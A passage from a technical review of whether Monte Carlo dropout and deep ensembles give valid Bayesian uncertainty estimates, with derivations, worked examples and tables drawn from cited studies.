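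Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same place. As the normal distributions narrow, or the grid becomes finer, the divergence grows without limit, but subtracting a suitable growing constant leaves a finite remainder:

$$\mathrm{QKL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log \frac{Q(W)}{p(W)}\right].$$

They call it the Quasi-KL divergence. $Q(W)$ is now the probability of a point and $p(W)$ is a density. The subtracted constant does not depend on $M$, so the gradients are the same as those Gal and Ghahramani used. Their proof also drops the original appendix's assumption that the columns of $M$ behave like random normal vectors, which may not hold after training. Dropout training therefore minimises a well-defined quantity.

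The repaired objective's lowest possible value is not zero, however, so a low value does not mean that $Q$ is close to the posterior. The objective also no longer gives a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, which Bayesian methods often maximise to choose settings such as the length-scale. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why dropout users have to tune such settings on validation data. They leave open whether minimising the Quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

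In their example, they approximate a normal distribution in several dimensions with one confined to fewer dimensions. The best approximation keeps the directions in which the target varies most. If a two-dimensional target has variances of 4 and 1 along its main axes and the approximation must lie on a line, it has variance 4 along the first axis and none along the second. A prediction that depends only on the second axis would wrongly appear certain.

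### Finitely many weight settings

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of $Q$. They fitted a regression model with ten weights, each multiplying a fixed function centred at a different input. They drew the true weights from the prior and gave every method the true noise level, so the model was correct and the exact posterior had a formula. Dropout on ten weights allows $2^{10}=1{,}024$ masked functions, and the true function was not one of them. Dropout gave the true function zero probability, and the divergence from the exact posterior to $Q$ was infinite. For the Gaussian approximations they tried, the divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2.

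The infinite score is weaker evidence against Monte Carlo dropout than it seems, because any finite set of points gets one, even five draws from the exact posterior. A distribution on a few points can also have the right mean and variance at every input, which are what users of Monte Carlo dropout look at.

Their objection to the location of the points is harder to answer. Training chooses only $M$, and every other weight setting in $Q$ is $M$ with some entries set to zero, wherever the posterior lies. Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore call the many peaks of $Q$ an artefact of the design, and the exact posterior in their experiment had a single peak.

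They also object that the dropout rate is arbitrary. $Q$ is a single point at the trained weights when the rate is 0 and a single point at zero when the rate is 1. Users generally pick a rate in between that gives good accuracy. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016), which derives the same link between dropout and variational inference, similarly warns that the uncertainty is effectively "fixed in advance" by the dropout rate.

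The one-weight model with nine observations at $x=1$ shows how much the dropout rate matters. Suppose the observations average 2. The exact posterior for $w$ then has mean 1.8 and, as before, variance 0.10. With weight decay set by the identity above, the expected dropout loss is lowest at $M=1.8$ for any rate below 1. $Q$ then puts probability $q$ on 1.8 and probability $p$ on 0, so the prediction at $x=1$ has mean $1.8q$ and variance $pq\times 1.8^2$. Gal and Ghahramani used each of the five rates in the table in at least one experiment.

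| Dropout rate | Mean at $x=1$ | Disagreement at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.79 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 1.71 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Exact posterior | 1.80 | 0.10 |

The disagreement varies by a factor of fifty even though the data are the same. A dropout rate of about 0.03 would give the correct variance, but finding that rate requires already knowing the correct variance. The table also contradicts a claim in Gal and Ghahramani's appendix that variational methods underestimate uncertainty unless the true posterior belongs to the approximating family. They used this claim to explain why dropout was overconfident about missing stretches of a solar irradiance record. When the rate is fixed by hand, dropout can overestimate or underestimate uncertainty, and its variance need not shrink as data accumulate.

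Gal replies to the charge that the dropout rate fixes the uncertainty by arguing that it fixes only the distribution of the masks. In a deep network, later layers can turn a fixed distribution in the first layer into almost any distribution of predictions. This agrees with the theorem by Foong and colleagues that a network with two hidden layers can produce nearly any dropout mean and variance. But Gal's construction needs the later layers to have almost no randomness, and he notes that this would sacrifice the ability to capture uncertainty. The construction also does not show that minimising the dropout loss leads to the right variance.

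### Learning the dropout rate

A more practical reply is to let the data set the rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a defect. A network with a fixed rate can reduce its disagreement only by shrinking its weights, and it needs large enough weights to fit the data. They therefore treat the rate as another quantity to optimise. For a layer with $K$ units to mask, the divergence from the prior becomes, up to a constant,

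$$\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\|M\|^2 - K\,\mathcal{H}(p), \qquad \mathcal{H}(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, so the entropy term pulls the dropout rate toward one half, more strongly in layers with many units. The squared-error term usually pulls the rate toward zero, more strongly with more data. Ordinary dropout training can omit the entropy term because it is constant when the rate is fixed.

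A mask of zeros and ones does not change smoothly with $p$, so gradient descent cannot adjust the rate directly. Gal and colleagues replace the mask with a smooth approximation. They draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

then multiply the unit's output by $1-\tilde z$. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the temperature $t$, which is 0.1 in their code, controls how sharply. At a rate of 0.2, a draw of $u=0.9$ gives $\tilde z = 0.9997$, which switches the unit off almost completely, and a draw of $u=0.5$ gives a value near zero, which keeps it.

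They tested the method on data from $y = 2x+8$ with noise of standard deviation 1, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the disagreement fell, the estimated noise approached 1, and the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. In a separate image-labelling network, the learned rates reached similar values from starting points between 0.05 and 0.5. The method therefore removes the arbitrary choice of rate and makes the disagreement respond to the amount of data.

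Concrete dropout had a lower test log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on eight of nine benchmark regression datasets. After a final step that refitted only the noise precision, its log-likelihood was higher on four and lower on five. On the energy-efficiency data, this step raised the log-likelihood from −2.30 to −0.84 without changing the prediction error. Refitting one constant can therefore change the log-likelihood by more than the difference between two dropout methods, which is a reason to be cautious about Gal and Ghahramani's benchmark results too. A deep Gaussian process, the kind of model dropout is supposed to approximate, ranked best on average.

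Learning the dropout rate does not guarantee the right variance either. In the one-weight example, switching the weight off raises the objective by 16.2, counting both the worse fit and the smaller prior penalty, while the entropy of one mask can lower it by at most $\log 2$, about 0.7. The objective is therefore lowest at a rate of about one in ten million, which gives a disagreement of 0.0000003 when the exact posterior variance is 0.10. A single weight is an extreme case, since a wide layer can lose one unit with little increase in the objective. But the member of $Q$'s family that minimises the repaired objective can still have almost none of the posterior's variance.

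### Dropout as a different model

Another defence gives up the claim that dropout approximates the posterior of an ordinary Bayesian network, and treats the random masks as part of the model. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) set out the idea, and Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2018), in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, developed it. A weight with a normal prior, multiplied by a mask that is 0 or 1, has the prior distribution

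$$p(w) = q\,\mathcal{N}(w;0,\sigma_0^2) + p\,\delta_0(w),$$

where $\delta_0$ puts all its probability on zero. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, and use it to express the belief that many variables do not matter. The weights leaving one unit share a mask, so the prior expects whole units to be irrelevant. The equivalence is exact and holds for any activation function.

This reading answers the complaint that dropout puts probability on zero weights for no reason, since zero weights are now part of the model. But Nalisnick and colleagues show that the dropout loss with weight decay corresponds to a lower bound on the objective for finding the most probable $M$ after averaging over the masks, so training produces a point estimate of $M$. Le Folgoc and colleagues, who suggest a similar reading, add that the masks at prediction time are drawn from the prior over masks, at the original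 dropout rate, rather than from a distribution updated by the data.

In the one-weight example with a dropout rate of 0.1, the spike-and-slab model starts with a 10% probability that the weight is off. After nine observations averaging 2, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to about one in 30 million, and the posterior variance of the weight is again 0.10. Dropout does not sample this model's posterior either, because it still switches the weight off in 10% of its passes, which gives a variance of 0.29.

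Separating the model from the method of inference makes it possible to keep the model and improve the inference. Nalisnick and colleagues did this with two alternative training schemes, which improved on standard Monte Carlo dropout in regression benchmarks.

The derivation supports a narrower conclusion than the original claim. Dropout defines a distribution over functions, and training with weight decay minimises a well-defined objective derived from Bayesian inference. But how closely that distribution matches the posterior depends on the dropout rate, the length-scale and the network, and the derivation does not bound the error. Interpreting disagreement between dropout samples as posterior variance therefore requires showing that the two distributions match, by comparing dropout with a reference posterior on a problem where one is available.

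## How dropout variance responds to the amount and location of data

The effect of more observations on dropout's variance is easiest to examine in a linear model, where the exact posterior and the dropout distribution both have simple formulas.

### Estimating an average with ten units

Suppose a network has no input and only has to estimate the average of some observations, such as the lengths of all bus journeys in a city. It has $K$ units, each with one weight, and its output is the sum of the weights that the dropout mask keeps. Ian Osband analysed this network in a 2016 workshop note. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2021) corrected his formula for the trained weight and extended the analysis.

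They assume that training gives every unit the same weight $w$. This is reasonable, because among all weights with a given total, equal ones have the smallest spread under dropout and therefore the lowest loss. If dropout keeps each unit with probability $q$, the number of surviving units has mean $Kq$ and variance $Kq(1-q)$. The output is $w$ times that number, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Kqw, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(f) = Kq(1-q)w^2.$$

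Let $m$ be the average of the observations. The squared error under random masks is then, up to a constant that does not depend on $w$,

$$Kq(1-q)w^2 + (Kqw - m)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by $2Kq$ gives $(1-q)w + Kqw = m$, and so

$$w = \frac{m}{Kq+1-q}.$$

Neither the weight nor the variance depends on the number of observations. With ten units, a keep probability of 0.9 and observations that average 1, the weight is 0.110 and the output has a standard deviation of 0.104. If the noise has variance 1, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.1 for 100 observations and 0.01 for 10,000. The dropout standard deviation is therefore about right at 100 observations, by coincidence, and about ten times too large at 10,000.

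The formulas also omit the variance of the observations. Noisier data should make the average more uncertain, but the trained weight depends on the data only through their average.

The dropout standard deviation is instead proportional to $m$. For temperatures that average 20 degrees Celsius, it is 2.1 degrees. Converting the same temperatures to kelvin raises their average to 293 and the dropout standard deviation to 31. Subtracting the average from every observation, a usual step in preparing data for a neural network, reduces the dropout standard deviation to zero. None of these changes affects how much information the observations provide about the average.

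The standard deviation also shrinks as the number of units $K$ grows. For large $K$ it is close to $m\sqrt{(1-q)/(Kq)}$, so it falls from 0.104 with 10 units to 0.033 with 100 and 0.011 with 1,000. The 1,000-unit network's standard deviation would be appropriate for about 9,000 observations, but it is the same whatever the size of the dataset.

Verdoja and Kyrki tested the formulas with 500 units and 3,200 observations that averaged 10. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other, so the posterior variance of the average was about 0.0003 and 0.031, respectively.

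| Dropout rate | Predicted variance | Measured, noise 1 | Measured, noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

The measured variances are all somewhat above the prediction, which Verdoja and Kyrki attribute to sampling noise. Weights that had not become exactly equal would also explain the excess, since they produce a larger spread for the same total. Either way, when the posterior variance differs by a factor of a hundred, the dropout variance differs by at most a third.

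Verdoja and Kyrki then trained small nonlinear networks on 32,000 points from functions of one input. When the target was a constant plus noise and the last layer had a bias (an added constant that dropout does not mask), training drove all the weights to zero and the network fit the constant with the bias alone, so the dropout variance disappeared. Without the bias, the variance was the same at every input and grew with the dropout rate. For targets that varied, the spread was larger where the output was larger. They note that nonlinear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken this effect. They did not vary the size of the dataset, so the tests confirm that the variance depends on the dropout rate and the output, but not that it is independent of the amount of data.

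### Copies of the data

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training on several copies of a dataset instead of one does not change the dropout distribution. This holds for any network architecture, loss function and fixed dropout rate, provided the regulariser (such as weight decay) stays the same.

The loss is an average over the examples plus the regulariser, so copying every example leaves it unchanged and the same weights minimise it. The dropout masks do not depend on the data, so the variance is unchanged too. A Bayesian model that treats the copies as independent observations would become much more certain. In the ten-unit example, a hundred copies would divide its posterior standard deviation by ten.

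Osband and colleagues concede that the result is "somewhat contrived", since real datasets are not made of copies. But a large random sample resembles many copies of a smaller one, because averages over the two are nearly equal. They also plot the dropout distribution for a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, and it does not narrow as new data arrive. Networks trained on resampled versions of the data gave more reasonable results.

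An agent can keep making mistakes if the spread of its predictions never narrows. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown success rates. Before each choice, it draws one prediction for each option and picks the option with the higher draw. If the draws come from a posterior, they concentrate on the true rates, and the agent settles on the better option. With dropout, the probability of picking the worse option never falls to zero.

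Suppose the success rates are 0.50 and 0.55, and the agent uses a separate ten-unit network for each option, with a dropout rate of 0.1. Even when both networks have learned the correct averages, the worse option gets the higher draw 34% of the time, whether the agent has made a hundred choices or a million.

### Weight decay and learned rates

A defender of dropout can reply that the regulariser should change with the amount of data. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the weight decay for a given prior and noise level is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Someone who doubles the dataset should therefore halve the weight decay, which changes the dropout distribution.

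In the linear example it changes in the wrong direction. With $n$ observations, a prior length-scale $l$ and a noise precision $\tau$, the trained weight becomes

$$w = \frac{m}{Kq + 1 - q + l^2/(\tau n)}.$$

As $n$ grows, the last term in the denominator shrinks, so the weight grows and increases the dropout variance. Osband and colleagues point out that the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is $\sqrt{(1-q)/(Kq)}$ whatever the weight decay. Weight decay can therefore reduce the standard deviation only by reducing the mean in the same proportion.

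Concrete dropout, which learns the dropout rate from the data, addresses the objection more directly. Gal and colleagues expect the rate to fall to zero as the data grow without limit. Their objective divides the entropy term by the number of examples, so duplicating the data changes the result. The table applies this objective to the ten-unit example, with an average of 1, a noise variance of 1 and a standard normal prior on each weight. The fixed-rate column follows the derivation in using weight decay that shrinks as the dataset grows.

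| Observations | Posterior standard deviation | Dropout, fixed rate of 0.1 | Learned rate | Dropout at the learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.094 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.103 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.104 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.104 | below $10^{-21}$ | below $10^{-11}$ |

Learning the dropout rate makes the spread shrink as data is added, but not at the same speed as the posterior's. The spread is twice the posterior's at 100 observations and nearly zero at 10,000. To match the posterior, the dropout rate would have to fall roughly as $K/n$, which is 0.001 at 10,000 observations, but the objective makes it fall roughly as $e^{-n/(2K^2)}$ once $n$ is much larger than $K^2$.

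In a wide layer, the same formula makes the opposite error and gives too large a standard deviation. With 1,000 units, the learned dropout rate is still 0.46 at 100,000 observations, and the dropout standard deviation is about nine times the posterior's. The effect of more data on a learned rate therefore depends on the network's width.

### Sensitivity to the dropout rate

The choice of a fixed dropout rate changed the disagreement fiftyfold in the one-weight example, and it matters in large networks too. In *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, Luna, Luna and Figueiredo trained a network with five hidden layers of 1,000 or 2,000 units on 17,000 records of Californian house prices, using a dropout rate of 0.5. They then made predictions at rates from 0.1 to 0.9 without retraining the network.

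For one house valued at $178,000, the standard deviation of the dropout predictions was $9,600 at a dropout rate of 0.1, $33,000 at 0.5 and $120,000 at 0.8. Luna and colleagues built 95% intervals for four houses. All four intervals missed the true value at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and all four contained it at 0.7 and 0.8. Across the test set, the error of the average prediction was lowest at rates between 0.4 and 0.6 and rose at higher rates, while the share of true values inside the intervals kept rising.

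Luna and colleagues built their intervals from the disagreement alone, without a noise variance. House prices vary even among houses with the same recorded features, so choosing the dropout rate at which 95% of the true values fall inside the intervals would make the disagreement cover this noise too. The disagreement would then no longer estimate epistemic uncertainty.

Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) found the same sensitivity in image classification in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*. A dropout rate of 0.1 worked best for all their networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but performed badly on ImageNet, a much larger collection, where they used 0.05. They called dropout "extremely sensitive" to the rate.

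Dropout also limits overfitting, which complicates the choice of rate. When Osawa and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a rate of 0.01, its accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher on the training images than on the validation images. At 0.1 the gap was 1.4 points. At 0.2 the network was 7.7 points less accurate on the training images than on the validation images, a sign that the masks were disrupting the fit. They chose 0.1 for its accuracy, log-likelihood and small gap, none of which measures whether the dropout predictions disagree by the right amount.

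### Why one hidden layer cannot be uncertain in a gap

A rate that gives the right spread on average can still give the wrong spread at particular inputs. Foong and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units cannot show in-between uncertainty under dropout, provided that dropout does not mask the inputs. Write the network as

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \epsilon_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x)), \qquad a_i(x) = u_i \cdot x + v_i,$$

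where $\epsilon_i$ is the dropout mask for unit $i$. Since the masks act only on the hidden units, $a_i(x)$ is the same in every pass. The masks are independent of one another, so the variances of the terms add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x)) = pq\sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2.$$

Along any straight line through the input space, each squared ReLU is either constant, or zero up to some point and a rising parabola beyond it. Both kinds of function are convex, meaning that a line segment joining two points on the graph never passes below the graph. The variance is a sum of these functions with positive coefficients, so it is also convex. The variance at any input between two others therefore never exceeds the larger of the variances at those two.

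For example, the dropout variance of the $|x|$ network is $pq\,x^2$, so at a dropout rate of 0.5 the standard deviation is half of $|x|$. If the data lie at $-1$ and $1$, the standard deviation is 0.5 at the data and zero halfway between them.

The proof uses only the form of the dropout distribution, so a better optimiser, a different prior or a different weight decay would not change the result. The variance also remains convex if the dropout rates are learned, even with a separate rate for every unit. The result extends to any activation function whose square is convex, which excludes TanH.

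The formula also suggests why the bands widened when Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated the carbon dioxide record with ReLU networks. Far from the data, the outputs of ReLU units keep growing, and so does the effect of masking them. The variance therefore increases with distance from the data, even though nothing measures that distance directly. TanH outputs level off, which fits the bounded uncertainty that Gal and Ghahramani found with TanH networks.

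Foong and colleagues also measured how closely dropout can match a variance that peaks in a gap between data clusters. They fitted a Gaussian process to two separated clusters of points on a line, then trained a dropout network with 50 hidden units to reproduce its mean and variance. This tests what the network can represent, not whether ordinary training would find it. The closest match had an almost constant variance, too low in the gap and too high outside it.

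### Comparison with reference posteriors

A convex variance can be correct, as in the one-weight model, where the exact epistemic variance is $x^2 v_n$. The theorem is evidence against dropout only if the exact posterior variance of a network with one hidden layer rises in gaps between data.

Foong and colleagues tested this on a regression problem with two inputs and two clusters of data, centred near $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. One reference came from 250,000 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples of a network with 50 hidden units. The other was the limit of a Bayesian network as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, which is a Gaussian process with an exact formula.

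The two references nearly agreed, and both had a much larger standard deviation between the clusters than at them. The dropout network, with a dropout rate of 0.05, was as confident between the clusters as at the data. Foong and colleagues set its weight decay from the prior and the number of examples, as Gal's derivation requires, so weight decay does not explain this overconfidence. Since all the methods used the same kind of network and the same prior, the difference comes from the dropout approximation.

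### Two hidden layers

A second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues prove by explicit construction that dropout can then represent almost any mean and variance.

Two units in the second hidden layer can compute the same non-negative function $s(x)$ and have outgoing weights of $1$ and $-1$. When the mask keeps both or drops both, their contributions sum to zero. When it keeps only one, the output shifts up or down by $s(x)$. The pair therefore leaves the mean prediction unchanged but adds a variance of $2pq\,s(x)^2$. Setting $s(x)=\sqrt{h(x)/(2pq)}$ produces any desired variance $h(x)$, including one that peaks in a gap in the data. For example, at a dropout rate of 0.05, a standard deviation of 1 at an input $x$ requires $s(x)\approx 3.2$.

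The remaining units in the second layer produce the mean. There are many of them, each with a small weight, so masking a few has little effect. The first layer also contains many copies of the same units, which average out the effect of its masks.

The construction fails if dropout also masks the inputs. In a network of any depth with a single input variable, the mask removes that variable with probability $p$, and the network then gives the same output everywhere. Foong and colleagues prove that if the dropout standard deviation is below $s$ at two points, the mean predictions there can differ by at most $2s\sqrt{2/p}$. At a dropout rate of 0.05, two predictions that differ by 1 therefore require a standard deviation of at least 0.079 at one of the two points, however much data there are. In a network with one hidden layer, masking the inputs makes the variance no longer convex, but the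 variance at the origin still cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround it.

### What training finds

To see whether ordinary training finds such weights, Foong and colleagues trained dropout networks with up to ten hidden layers of 50 units on the same two clusters. They divided the reference Gaussian process's standard deviation by dropout's at 300 inputs along the line through the clusters. A ratio above 1 means dropout is overconfident.

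The ratio was often around 10 between the clusters and somewhat below 1 at the clusters. Adding layers did not help. A prior with smaller variance made dropout less overconfident between the clusters but more underconfident at them, especially in the deeper networks. Tests with five inputs and three hidden layers gave similar results.

One possible explanation is that the optimiser never reaches the good solutions. To test this, Foong and colleagues started from a good solution by training a network with two hidden layers to match the mean and variance of the reference, including its in-between uncertainty. They then gradually replaced this objective with the ordinary dropout loss and continued training for 100,000 iterations. The in-between uncertainty disappeared, and they concluded that the objective is at least partly responsible.

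This is unsurprising given the dropout loss. Variance in a gap does not affect the squared error, because there are no observations there, and weight decay discourages the non-zero weights required by the pair of cancelling units.

Foong and colleagues then tested whether this matters in practice, using a dataset on the condition of naval propulsion systems with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. Each method started with five random examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the example with the highest predictive variance. This procedure, called active learning, should do better than random choice if the variance identifies inputs with high epistemic uncertainty. The table gives the test error (root mean squared error) after the last addition, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1.

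| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen by variance | Gaussian process, random | Dropout, chosen by variance | Dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing examples by variance instead of at random cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three or more. Choosing by dropout variance tripled the error of a network with one hidden layer and made little difference with more layers. The Gaussian process also had lower error than the dropout networks when the examples were random, so some of its advantage comes from the model and not from its uncertainty. Comparing chosen with random examples within each method avoids this problem.

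The dropout networks failed to sample many of the clusters in the data. Foong and colleagues attribute this to dropout not reducing its uncertainty at clusters it had already sampled heavily. Dropout's insensitivity to the amount of data thus also distorts where it is uncertain, because a region that already has many examples can keep a high variance and lead to more sampling there. The experiment is small, with at most 55 training examples and 50 units in each layer, and used only one dropout rate, 0.05.

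### Nearly constant variance across a gap

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2026), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found a similar failure with a different dropout rate and different reference models. They drew 15, 50 or 150 points from a curve made of a sine wave and a random quadratic, with inputs between $-1.3$ and $1.3$, excluding the interval from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a rate of 0.15. The reference models were a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler.

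All three methods predicted the curve better with more points. With little noise in the data, both references had narrow bands near the points and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout variance was nearly constant across the whole range, whether the network had 15, 50 or 150 points. With four times as much noise, the dropout variance increased but was still about the same in the gap as elsewhere.

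A test with two inputs gave the same result. The training data surrounded a circular hole where the true function oscillated. The Gaussian process had higher variance inside the hole. A dropout network with two hidden layers of 124 units made large errors there, but its variance was no higher than elsewhere.

Djupskås and colleagues tested only one dropout rate and used the same weight decay for all dataset sizes. Their Bayesian network had TanH units and their Gaussian process had a standard smooth covariance function, so neither reference is the posterior of the ReLU network they trained with dropout. Their experiment shows that dropout lacked in-between uncertainty, but it is weaker evidence about how well dropout approximates its own model's posterior. Foong and colleagues' experiments are stronger on that point because they matched the network design and the prior. Both groups worked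 with small networks and few inputs, and Djupskås and colleagues say further experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method entirely.

They also repeated the training with different random seeds. The mean predictions changed from seed to seed, but the dropout variance was flat each time. Across 100 seeds, the mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156, so if two users each trained once on the same data, one could get a much better fit than the other.

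When Djupskås and colleagues combined the predictions of networks trained from several seeds, the variance increased in the gap and beyond the data, much as it did in the references. The match was even closer when they combined networks trained without dropout. The variance increased because networks from different seeds made similar predictions where there were data and different predictions elsewhere. Varying the dropout masks had not produced this increase.

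## What disagreement between independently trained networks measures

Djupskås and colleagues' networks, trained from different seeds, disagreed more where they should have, but the disagreement may still have been too large or too small. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not derive how large it should be when they proposed deep ensembles. Later researchers have tried to work this out, mostly by asking whether the members resemble samples from a posterior.

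### The case without a posterior

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues worried that limited computing power forces Bayesian neural networks to use crude approximations, and that a prior chosen for convenience can produce unreasonable uncertainty even when the inference is good. They also found it more plausible that dropout acts as an ensemble with shared weights than as a posterior, at least when the dropout rate isn't tuned on the training data.

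Lakshminarayanan and colleagues distinguished averaging over models from combining them, and put ensembles in the second category. Bayesian averaging assumes that one function in the family is the true one, and spreads probability over the candidates until there is enough data to identify it. Combining models can produce a function that no single member could represent, so it may help when the true function is not in the family.

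Under squared error, the gain from combining has an exact size. If $f$ is the value of the true function at some input, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-f)^2 = (\mu_*-f)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2.$$

The left side is the average member's squared error, and the last term is the disagreement. In the bus example, the ensemble of five predicted 33 minutes with a disagreement of 6. If the true average is 36 minutes, the members' squared errors average 15 and the ensemble's is 9. If the true average is 50 minutes, the figures are 295 and 289, so the difference is 6 both times. Whatever the true average, disagreement equals the amount by which the ensemble's squared error is lower than its members' average, and it does not measure the error that remains. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to forecasts of El Niño, gives the more general result that, for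 the usual convex losses, an ensemble never does worse than its members do on average.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues first tested deep ensembles on 20 points from $y=x^3$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. When they trained five networks on squared error and used only their disagreement to measure uncertainty, the uncertainty bands were worse than those from a single network that also predicted a variance. An ensemble of five networks that each predicted a variance improved the bands further, especially far from the training data.

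Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that disagreement between networks gave intervals that were too narrow on a large dataset for predicting the release years of songs. Intervals meant to contain 80% of the test answers contained 20% when they came from disagreement alone. If the errors were normally distributed, the variance from disagreement would be about 4% of the total variance. They concluded correctly that disagreement underestimates the true predictive uncertainty, but it is not supposed to cover noise in the target. We therefore can't tell from this test whether 4% is too little for the epistemic part.

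Ensembles of five networks had a better log-likelihood than dropout on eight of the ten regression benchmarks that Gal and Ghahramani used, although several of the differences were within the error bars. Dropout had the lower prediction error on eight of the ten. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Dropout | Five networks, disagreement only | One network with a variance head | Five networks with variance heads |
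|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.99 | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −5.68 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Protein | 2.89 | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

On the energy data, the variance head accounted for more than half of the improvement over dropout. On the naval data, where prediction errors were close to zero, disagreement alone did as well as anything else. These scores are good evidence that the complete method works, but only weak evidence about what the disagreement measures.

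Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried training each ensemble member on its own resampled dataset, and performance got worse. A resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples in the original.

### Two weights and one observation

A model with two weights shows how an ensemble's disagreement compares with a posterior. Let

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,$$

with noise variance 1 and an independent standard normal prior on each weight. There is one observation, $y=1$ at $x=(1,0)$. It provides information about $w_1$ only, so the posterior for $w_1$ has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, while $w_2$ keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1.

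Each member of an ensemble starts with weights drawn from the standard normal distribution and is trained by gradient descent on $\frac12(1-w_1)^2$. The loss does not contain $w_2$, so training moves $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ where it started. A member that starts at $(-0.3,\,0.8)$ ends at $(1,\,0.8)$, and one that starts at $(1.4,\,-1.1)$ ends at $(1,\,-1.1)$. At the input $(1,0)$ every member predicts 1, so the disagreement is 0. At $(0,1)$ each member predicts its own starting value of $w_2$, so the disagreement is 1.

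The posterior variances at these two inputs are 0.5 and 1. The ensemble is too confident at $(1,0)$ because all its members fit the same noisy observation exactly. If the observation had no noise, the posterior variances would be 0 and 1, and the ensemble would match them.

The match at $(0,1)$ requires starting weights with the same variance as the prior. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the disagreement there is $\alpha^2$, which is 0.01 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 9 for $\alpha=3$. More generally, Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that when members fit the training data exactly in this way, their variance at a new input is $\alpha^2$ times the squared length of the part of that input orthogonal to all the training inputs. In Young's experiments, the formula's median relative error was 1.9%. Practitioners usually choose $\alpha$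 to make training run smoothly, without considering their beliefs about the function, so the scale of the disagreement is a by-product of a training setting, even though its geometry reflects the data.

### Weight decay and more data

In the two-weight model, weight decay adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss. With $\lambda=1$, the value that corresponds to the prior, the loss has a single minimum at $(0.5,\,0)$. Every member converges to it from any initialization, so the disagreement is zero at all inputs. The ensemble matches the posterior mean exactly but captures none of the posterior variance.

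The disagreement in $w_2$ fades gradually during training. If $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps, $w_2$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$ and its variance in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the variance is 0.37 at $t=50$ and 0.00005 at $t=500$. Two people with the same model and data could therefore report very different uncertainties if one trained for longer.

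Data can also remove the disagreement while uncertainty remains. Without weight decay, and with $n$ observations at $(1,0)$ and another $n$ at $(0,1)$, the squared error has one minimum, the least-squares solution, and all members reach it. That solution is still uncertain, because observations with different noise would give a different solution. The table gives the variances at either input.

| Observations at each input | Ensemble disagreement | Posterior variance | Variance of the estimate over new datasets |
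|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
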